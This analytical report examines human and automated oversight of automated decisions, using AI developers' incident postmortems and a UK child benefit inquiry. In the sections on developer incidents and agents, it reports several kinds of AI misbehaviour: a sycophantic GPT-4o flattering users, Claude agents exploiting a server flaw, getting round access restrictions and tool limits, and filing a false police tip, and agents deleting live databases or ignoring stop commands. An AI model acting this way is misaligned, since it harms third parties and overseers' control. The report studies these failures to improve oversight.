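In the original fault, a clerk who has only the family's file cannot tell the false zero from a true one, so she will reverse wrong and right stops equally often (d = a). The break-even point is then a / (a + a), or one half, so her review reduces mistakes only if the program is wrong more than half the time. With f at 2% and a at 1%, she would correct 2 of the 200 wrong stops and wrongly reverse 98 right ones, leaving 296 mistakes instead of 200.

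Usually only some failures leave a trace in the file. If 75% of wrong stops do, and the clerk catches 80% of those, d is 60%. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely from whether the overseer notices them. Training, rest and more time per file could raise the 80%, but only new information can raise the 75%. That information might come from a phone call to the family, or from last year's record if the clerk's copy does not come from the same corrupted import.

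A reviewer can also lose her independence by seeing the AI's answer first. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies an arrangement that prevents this. One person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

The review formula shows why this could work well. Suppose each clerk is right 90% of the time and everyone's mistakes are independent. The arrangement corrects a wrong stop only if both clerks are right, so d is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. It spoils a right stop only if both clerks are wrong, so a is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. About 12% of cases would need the second clerk.

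Berger and colleagues tested the arrangement using more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. It was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. All of that gain came from cases in which the AI was right, because people who see correct advice often reject it. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did about 12 points worse than people who had seen the advice, because people working alone tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. Hiding the program's answer is therefore not enough to catch technical failures, since two clerks who both read the same false zero will still confirm the stop.

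### Referring only the doubtful cases

An agency can save time by sending a clerk only the cases in which the program is likely to be wrong. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea to 1970, the date of Chow's rule. Let p be the probability that the program is wrong about a case, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of a review. Chow's rule refers the case to a person when the expected cost of leaving it alone exceeds the cost of review:

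pL > c, or p > c/L

At $40 an hour, a three-minute review costs $2. If a wrong stop does $200 worth of harm, the program should refer every case with more than a 1% chance of error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for a review is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, so the model decides alone only when its estimated chance of being right is above 80%.

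Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops that assumption and refers a case only if p exceeds c/L plus the chance that the case is still wrong after review. For a clerk with detection rate d and false override rate a, and with both kinds of mistake costing L, this works out as

p > (a + c/L) / (a + d)

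With the same figures as before, the threshold rises from 1% to 3.3%. A less reliable clerk should see fewer cases.

Referring some decisions to a clerk can work better than having her check them all. Suppose the program refers 1,000 of its 10,000 stops, including 120 of the 200 wrong ones. The clerk corrects 72 of those and wrongly reverses about 9 correct ones, which leaves 137 mistakes, compared with 178 if she checked every stop. She also finishes in 50 hours instead of 500. An agency can find out whether it gets such results only by testing the program and the clerks together. *READY or Not* (2026) takes this approach to deciding when AI agents are ready for use in companies.

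The program has to estimate p because nobody knows its true value, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates are wrong. A silent failure can make them very wrong. If a program receives a count of zero children and applies the rule "no children, no payment", the rule leaves no uncertainty about the result, so the program estimates p as close to zero and the case never reaches the clerk.

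In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of referral on 16 models that classify satellite images. They added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the images. On clean images, setting aside the 10% of cases in which a model was least confident made the remaining answers more accurate. That gain shrank to nothing as the damage increased, and for some models setting cases aside made the remaining answers less accurate. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15% and the models were still overconfident.

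The researchers suggest using signals other than the model's confidence. One option is a filter that checks each input before it reaches the model, which Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector. A filter that runs before the import program could detect a blank and refer the case, but one that runs after it would receive an ordinary zero.

### Watching the totals

Suppose the registry's new file layout causes 80 wrong stops a year on top of the usual 200, all with full confidence. The failure rate rises from 2% to 2.8%. How many cases does an analyst need before she can tell this from chance? By convention, she might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of noticing a real change (statisticians call these the significance level and the power). The number of outcomes she needs is then roughly

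(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.028 × 0.972) / 0.008² ≈ 5,700

from before the change, and as many again from after it. At 10,000 stops a year, the second batch takes nearly seven months to collect, and in that time the fault stops the payments of about 46 families. If long experience has already established the 2%, about 2,700 new outcomes are enough. Large faults show up much sooner. A jump from 2% to 10% takes only about 135 outcomes on each side, or five days' worth.

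For each outcome, someone has to determine whether the stop was right. The analyst cannot count the clerk's overrides, because the clerk doesn't see the false zeros either. She could count successful appeals, but not every family appeals. If half do, the rate she observes rises only from 1% to 1.4%, and she needs about 11,600 outcomes before and the same number after. It might be better to have someone phone the families in a random sample of stops.

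Totals that need no verdict are available sooner. The number of households without children, for example, is available the next morning, and a sudden jump would be suspicious even if each record looked normal. But the analyst must have thought to count it, and each extra figure she watches adds to the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent figures and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, she should expect one false alarm, on average, every time she looks.

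Monitoring can detect the fault only after some families have lost money, but it has to succeed only once. An analyst who finds the fault can have all 80 wrong stops reversed together, while the clerk reviewing cases must recognise each one separately.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gives reasons to expect d to fall as the software improves. She wrote about industrial plants and flight decks where automatic controllers had taken over the routine work. Designers who considered human operators unreliable automated as much of the job as they could and left people the tasks they did not know how to automate. The operator also had to watch the controller and take over when it failed. The plant is likely to be behaving strangely then, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

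Automation gives operators less chance to maintain their manual control skills. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long time only watching, the expert may perform like the novice. Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

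Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has to act before she has time to do this.

Limited attention also weakens human checks. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the process, but someone still has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also mask a growing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways.

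Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift and practice on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. Organizations could also plant known errors among the cases a reviewer sees. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* investigates this for visual search, where people tend to miss rare targets. This tendency affects even trained radiologists and airport screeners, and has proved hard to reduce. Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it.

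Bainbridge's argument fits a control room better than a benefits office, where a clerk reads files instead of watching a dial and can usually take another ten minutes over a difficult one. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. Loss of skill seems the more serious worry for the clerk. If she spends years approving the program's stops and never works out an entitlement herself, she may catch fewer wrong stops and overturn more correct ones.

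### Automated checks in place of people

Software could do the checking instead. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives simple examples, such as testing whether an invoice's total equals the subtotal plus tax and fees, less any discount. A mismatch means there is an error, though it may be in the original invoice. The benefits agency could have a rule that cancels a stop if all of a family's children have disappeared from the record since last month and the registry shows no move, death or eighteenth birthday.

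An automated check also has detection and false override rates, so the same formula applies. Suppose the agency's automated rules together catch 40% of wrong stops and wrongly override 0.1% of correct ones. The table compares these rules with the human checks, assuming the two clerks make mistakes independently.

| Check on 10,000 stops | Detection rate | False override rate | Wrong decisions if f = 2% | Wrong decisions if f = 0.5% |
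|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 200 | 50 |
| One clerk | 60% | 1% | 178 | 120 |
| Two clerks who do not see the program's answer | 81% | 1% | 136 | 109 |
| Automated rules | 40% | 0.1% | 130 | 40 |

The rules give the best results in both columns although they catch the fewest errors. When failures are rare, almost every decision is already correct and a check can only make it worse, so a low false override rate matters more than a high detection rate. At f = 0.5%, cutting the false override rate a by 0.1 percentage points helps about as much as raising the detection rate d by 20 points. The rules also run in seconds and are not affected by fatigue.

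Automated rules do better in this example because these figures favor them. A badly written rule might spoil 5% of right stops every night. A rule that reads the same corrupted import as the main program is no more independent than a clerk who reads it. Above all, someone has to foresee a failure before writing a rule for it, so d may be zero for failures that nobody foresaw. A clerk might still notice that something is odd, and she can phone the family. Language models may narrow this advantage, since they can look for problems without a separate rule for each one, and a developer has reported that a model found a bug that human reviewers had missed.

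How quickly a system can fail can determine whether to rely on a person or a machine, regardless of their error rates. Bainbridge argued that a plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

With more time, software can find the suspicious cases and people can decide them. Chohlas-Wood simulated this for American food benefits, using federal audit data on real payment errors. In one version, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and staff search the riskiest. They take ten minutes to check each part of a case, such as earned income, and have a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it. In another version, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies. It catches 80% of the errors visible in the file,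 and 80% of its flags are real errors. A reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. On these assumptions, a reviewer working through flags corrects seven or eight errors an hour, while someone searching cases clears at most three parts of a case in the same time.

The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions with error rates of at least 6%, the level at which states will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. Flags alone brought 19 of them below 6%, searching alone 25, and the two combined 26. Where searching alone and the combination both succeeded, searching alone typically cost about seven times as much. The detection rates are assumptions, and Chohlas-Wood says it remains an open question whether AI can flag these errors reliably enough. The result for flags alone depended most on which errors the AI could detect. Flags brought 14 jurisdictions below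 6% when the AI could detect only a narrow range of errors, and all 27 when it could also detect income that applicants had not reported, which requires information from outside the file.

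## What developers' incident reports show

In early August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began to complain that its answers had got worse. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from normal user feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September, traces the decline to three bugs in the software that runs the model, not in the model itself.

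### Three bugs at once

One bug was a routing error. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Starting on August 5, its system mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, which made the answers worse. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

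The error affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even at an error rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance that at least one is misrouted. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. On Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude, the misrouted share of requests never rose above 0.18%.

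On August 25 engineers installed a faulty setting on the servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Some answers to English questions then contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. These failures were easy to notice, as Bainbridge wanted failures in automatic systems to be. The engineers rolled the change back after eight days, whereas the routing error lasted a month.

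The remaining bug involved how a language model picks its next word. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random from the most likely tokens. To avoid nonsense, it includes only enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. This requires sorting the probabilities, which is complicated because the model is spread over many chips.

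In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely. In a simplified example, the top probability is 0.401, and the nearest number in the 16-bit format is about 0.4004. If one step records the maximum as 0.401 and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value is at least that high, the most likely token is dropped.

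The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the precision mismatch and removed the workaround because they believed they had resolved the root cause. The workaround had been hiding another fault, in the approximate search that the software used to find the most likely tokens quickly. The search was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, where they hardly matter, but for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

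This fault was very hard to reproduce because its effects depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, after users had reported problems consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code for that model too, as a precaution. It then switched to an exact search, which turned out to slow the models much less than it once had.

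Before the decline, Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, its engineers made spot checks, and it released new software to a small "canary" group first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one bad token may not change the final answer. The evaluations were also noisy. On a test of 1,000 random questions, a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, an error affecting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the score by less than one point, which is smaller than the standard error. A test that did not pass through the live routing system could not have found the routing error.

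Privacy rules slowed diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. No one immediately connected the jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's routine change. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations, adding a test for unexpected characters, and planning to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

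### A bug that passed code review

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from the spring of 2026, in which three changes affected different users on different dates and together looked like a general decline.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default "effort", which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter delays. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after users said they would rather wait. The change was closer to a bad policy than a technical failure, since the engineers knew roughly what they were giving up and a notice in the program explained it. Most users still kept the default after Anthropic made the setting easier to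 see and change.

On April 16, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The limit was 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

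The third change is the most relevant to human oversight, because so many people and programs had checked it. When Claude works on a programming task, its earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so it can check why it made each edit. On March 26, engineers released a change to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If Claude had worked out before a long lunch break that it must leave a file alone because the payroll program depends on it, that reasoning would be gone by mid-afternoon, and Claude might well edit the file. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner, probably because each request now had to process text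 that the system would otherwise have stored.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for engineers to reproduce. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the other code needed to understand it, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

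These human reviewers were far better placed to catch an error than the benefits clerk, because they were presumably skilled programmers whose job included blocking bad changes. But the bug arose from the interaction of three systems, so a reviewer who read only the changed lines may not have seen the evidence. The result for Opus 4.6 suggests that supplying more code is not always enough.

The case supports using a capable model as an additional reader, and Anthropic is extending its automated reviewer's access to related code. But it is not enough to justify replacing the human reviewers with a model. The test involved a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic does not say how often Opus 4.7 flags sound code. If one change in 200 contained such a bug, a reviewer that caught every one but also flagged 5% of sound changes would raise about ten false alarms for each real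 bug. Anthropic also did not report giving human reviewers the extra code and asking them to look again.

Anthropic credits the users who sent in feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. These users were not overseers under Gaube and colleagues' definition, because nobody had assigned them the job. The engineers who collected their complaints and looked for a common cause were doing system monitoring, which succeeded where case review of the code had failed. But the monitoring was slow, and it depended on users who could tell that something was wrong. A programmer who uses Claude all day can often tell, having a good idea of how it normally behaves, but a family that receives one letter about its housing payment has nothing to compare it with.

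### Testers who sensed a problem

Some people at OpenAI had doubts about an update to GPT-4o before its release in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation a few days later.

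OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The frank answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if user ratings make up 40% of the total, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

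Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style. OpenAI decided not to hold back the update on the basis of these impressions alone.

The trial was poor evidence against the testers' judgment because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model that had learned to please people in the short term would also please the people in the trial. Meta's pipelines had a similar weakness when the data used to check a new model contained the same corruption as its training data.

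In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the testers had some epistemic access but little causal power. They could report a doubt but apparently could not stop the release. Their vague impression was a good reason to wait, even though it was weak evidence, because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice, and a short delay would have done little harm compared with the risk to them. OpenAI had some reason to go ahead, since testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, but it does not say how often that happened.

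OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals showed that something was wrong. That night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the metrics look good. It also began adding a sycophancy evaluation to its release process and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

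### How long the repairs took

| Change | Introduced | Fix or rollback began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude routing error | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Claude stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Claude token search | August 25, 2025 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | 10 and 18 |
| Claude Code lower effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
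| Claude Code length limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |
| GPT-4o sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | April 28 | 4 |

Most of this time was spent working out what was wrong. OpenAI had one recent release to suspect and could return to a working version, whereas Anthropic had several overlapping changes to consider, and undoing the wrong one would have left the fault in place. A rollback can also take time to reach all users. Anthropic began correcting the routing error on September 4, finished on its own platforms and Google's cloud by September 16, and was still rolling out the correction on Amazon's cloud when it published its account.

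A rollback does not undo what has already happened. OpenAI restored GPT-4o's earlier version within days, but by then some users may have left a job or stopped taking a medicine because the withdrawn version encouraged them to.

### When the software acts by itself

Unlike a chatbot's users, who can complain about its answers, people whose systems an AI agent acts on may not know that it exists. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on one of its tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

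Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including one about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model used a Philadelphia police form to submit a false tip about seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

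The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The tip had gone to spam and never reached a detective, so nobody outside Anthropic had reason to report a problem. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The order in which Anthropic searched its records helps explain the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a review begun in July started with cybersecurity tests, where the worst incidents seemed most likely, and only later moved on to milder incidents. That order was reasonable, but it left a false police tip until late in the review.

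There were also more records than people could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test to the open internet. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only after noticing the omission in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. At three minutes each, a person would need 460,000 hours, or about 300 working years, to read the flagged transcripts. People can decide what to look for and can read the few dozen worst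 cases, but software has to do most of the searching.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools work reliably. Rijo reports that the tools blocked every case in the October report. This is encouraging, but blocking known cases is weak evidence that the tools would block actions nobody has seen yet.

In other cases, an agent has done its damage too quickly for anyone to intervene. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, describes how a coding agent at the start-up PocketOS found an access key in the company's code during a routine task in April 2026, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports what appears to be the same case and adds that the agent then apologised.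 In July, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. These accounts are second-hand and less dependable about causes than an engineer's post-mortem would be.

If they are broadly right, a person watching the screen would have been little use at PocketOS. Human oversight could still have worked if the agent had needed someone's approval before deleting anything. Measures that require no reviewer could also have worked, such as denying the agent any key to the live database and storing backups where it could not reach them. Restoring an earlier version of the agent would not have recovered any records.

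### Why incident counts give no failure rate

Public databases collect cases of this kind. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns an agent that in February 2026 reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes the database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Its editors number each incident, and the numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

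The editors added 148 incidents between May and July, 36% more than the 109 they added in the previous three months. The increase does not show that AI did more harm. Atherton, who compiles the roundups, warns that the entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. After reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, for example, he searched back through the local press and added a cluster of older incidents. His roundup for February to April describes similar searches of Balkan news. The May to July additions also include a wrongful arrest from 2021.

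Totals for past years change too. TechRound gives 346 incidents for 2025, and Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives 362. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) says the database continually updates its counts, including those for earlier years, which may explain the difference.

Many of the incidents are not technical failures. Of the 148 new incidents, 64 fall under scams, political influence operations or sexual imagery, where the software usually did what its user wanted. Only 18 concern vehicles, robots and other physical systems, and 8 concern public power, civil rights and automated decisions by institutions. An earlier analysis in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 51% of the database's incidents as intentionally caused.

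The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that had recorded far more, about 17,629 incidents and hazards, by mid-September 2026. Its entries are based on news articles and include hazards, so an event can qualify before it harms anyone. One entry from September 14, for example, is a warning by China's Minister of State Security about the threats AI poses. The difference between 1,618 and 17,629 is therefore at least partly due to what each project counts.

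A failure rate needs a denominator, the number of decisions that the systems made. If N systems' decisions include a share f that are wrong, and a share r of the wrong ones become public incidents, the expected count is

C = N × f × r

Suppose one program makes a million decisions, of which 1% are wrong, and another makes ten million, of which 0.1% are wrong. If one wrong decision in a thousand reaches the news, each program produces ten reported incidents, although the first is ten times as likely to get a given case wrong. The number of reported incidents would also double if journalists became twice as good at finding failures. For silent failures, the share that gets reported may be close to zero.

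Incident counts don't show how many wrong decisions AI systems made, because one incident can include thousands of them. The database has a single entry for Discord, a chat service whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images in July 2026. The OECD finds that the incidents it tracks have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share could fall simply because newspapers are publishing more about AI companies' profits.

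Anthropic's figure of 0.8% is more useful because it is a share of a known number of requests. But it applies to only one bug and measures misrouted requests rather than wrong answers. Anthropic also says it does not usually publish this much technical detail, so its reports are not a random sample of what goes wrong.

### Two outages in one week

Deciding whether AI caused a failure can also be difficult. Microsoft's online office software failed worldwide for roughly a day on November 12, 2026. On November 13, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures nationwide for more than four hours. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either failure to AI.

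In its early explanation, Microsoft said that a fault from a network upgrade had lain dormant until a later change exposed it. At the FAA, a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site when a router began to flood others in the air traffic system. The backup communications ran on the same network, so they could not take over. Officials did not link the outage to SMART, an AI system for planning air traffic, although the FAA had expanded it to the whole country only three days earlier.

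Investigators can also miss AI's role in a failure. Roda warns that AI tools can write or apply changes to software faster than people can check them, and a faulty line of code looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Unless an organisation records who or what made each change, an investigator may never learn that AI was involved. On the present evidence, a database of AI incidents would be right to leave out both November outages, although Microsoft's dormant fault behaved much like the one that Anthropic's workaround had hidden for eight months.

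## What official inquiries into government decisions found

A company decides what goes into its own post-mortem. Official inquiries and courts can usually obtain emails and case files that an organisation would rather keep private, so they are better at establishing who knew of a failure and when. Four well-documented cases concern child benefit in the UK, penalties for job seekers in Australia, unemployment fraud in Michigan and the accounts of British post offices.

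These systems matched records, counted days, averaged wages and added up cash, and none of the failures came from machine learning. An engineer could read the rule behind a wrong result and often rerun a corrected rule on old cases, which is much harder with a neural network. But the errors also came from problems that any automated system can have, such as gaps in its data, untested changes, and staff who relied on the same faulty record the computer used.

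Inquiries seldom examine checks that worked. The British child benefit case is a partial exception, because auditors could compare a pilot that included an important human check with a larger scheme that omitted it.

### Flights out and no flight home

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must generally live in the UK, but some move abroad without telling HMRC. In 2024 HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and returned the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

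The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes gaps in the travel records. The records showed who intended to fly, so a parent who cancelled a trip because of illness could appear to have left. They covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. The same happened to people who flew out of Belfast, came back through Dublin and crossed the land border.

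HMRC knew that the records could not prove where someone lived, so in the pilot, experienced staff searched payroll tax records for signs of a continuing job in the UK before they contacted anyone. They removed 527 of 4,183 matches this way, and those families kept receiving their payments without interruption.

HMRC dropped the payroll check before it expanded the scheme. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and the temporary staff who replaced them seemed unable to make the judgments the check required. At a workshop in May 2025, operational and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk. Staff at the workshop also approved a 14-page form with more than 70 questions for people who had travelled to most European countries.

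Another of the changes was unplanned. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the expanded scheme looked back five years, so it could flag parents for an absence that ended before their child was born. HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun. The change did not show up in the totals because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. It stopped each family's payments immediately and gave them a month to prove that they lived in the UK. HMRC told the auditors that this was not automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments by hand. But staff acted on the software's match before anyone had looked at the payroll records, so the match largely determined the decision.

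Claimants noticed the problem before HMRC did. In the week beginning September 15, HMRC took 132 calls about the scheme, equal to 4% of active enquiries. Two weeks later it took 1,131, or 13%. It had expected more calls as the scheme grew, and complaints about Child Benefit in general were not rising. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes reports of hundreds of wrongly targeted households in Northern Ireland, followed by others across Britain. HMRC recognised the problem around mid-October, but in the week beginning October 20 it opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month.

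HMRC fixed the errors fairly quickly because it had a list of everyone it had suspended and could search the payroll records again. It trained the new staff to do a simpler version of the check it had considered too hard for them, and by mid-November it had reinstated 5,327 payments. Other parents could confirm their eligibility by phone. Of the enquiries that confirmed a family was eligible, HMRC had finished 93% by the end of December. It backdated the payments, but could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63.

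### How many suspensions were wrong

HMRC and the auditors have published very different error rates for the scheme, mostly because they counted at different times or divided by different totals.

| Stage and date | Ineligible | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2,245 | 3,656 enquiries opened | 61% |
| Pilot | 2,245 | 4,183 matches investigated | 54% |
| Rollout, November 2025 | 1,000 | 11,800 closed cases | 8% |
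| Rollout, February 2026 | 9,600 | 23,300 closed cases | 41% |
| Rollout, April 2026 | 9,010 | 23,794 matches investigated | 38% |
| Rollout, July 2026 | 9,300 | 23,700 closed cases | 39% |

The monthly figures come from a letter by HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). The November figure, which suggested that 92% of the suspended families were eligible, was too high because parents living in the UK had good reason to reply quickly and HMRC did not close most of the ineligible cases until January and February. The ineligible share then fell from 41% to 39% as some claimants successfully challenged their decisions.

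The auditors' figure for April is lower than HMRC's 40% for the same month because the auditors treated 507 challenged decisions as unresolved. They counted 14,156 families (59%) who lost payments without warning and whom HMRC then cleared, 8,829 through an enquiry that confirmed they were eligible and 5,327 through the late payroll check. By July the total was about 14,400. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 suspended claimants were eligible.

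The lack of an early payroll check could not by itself have caused the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the families whom the check cleared, whether it came early or late. An early check would, however, have spared several thousand families a suspension. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of proof. Some of the families cleared may therefore have been ineligible. The five-year search may also have produced weaker matches.

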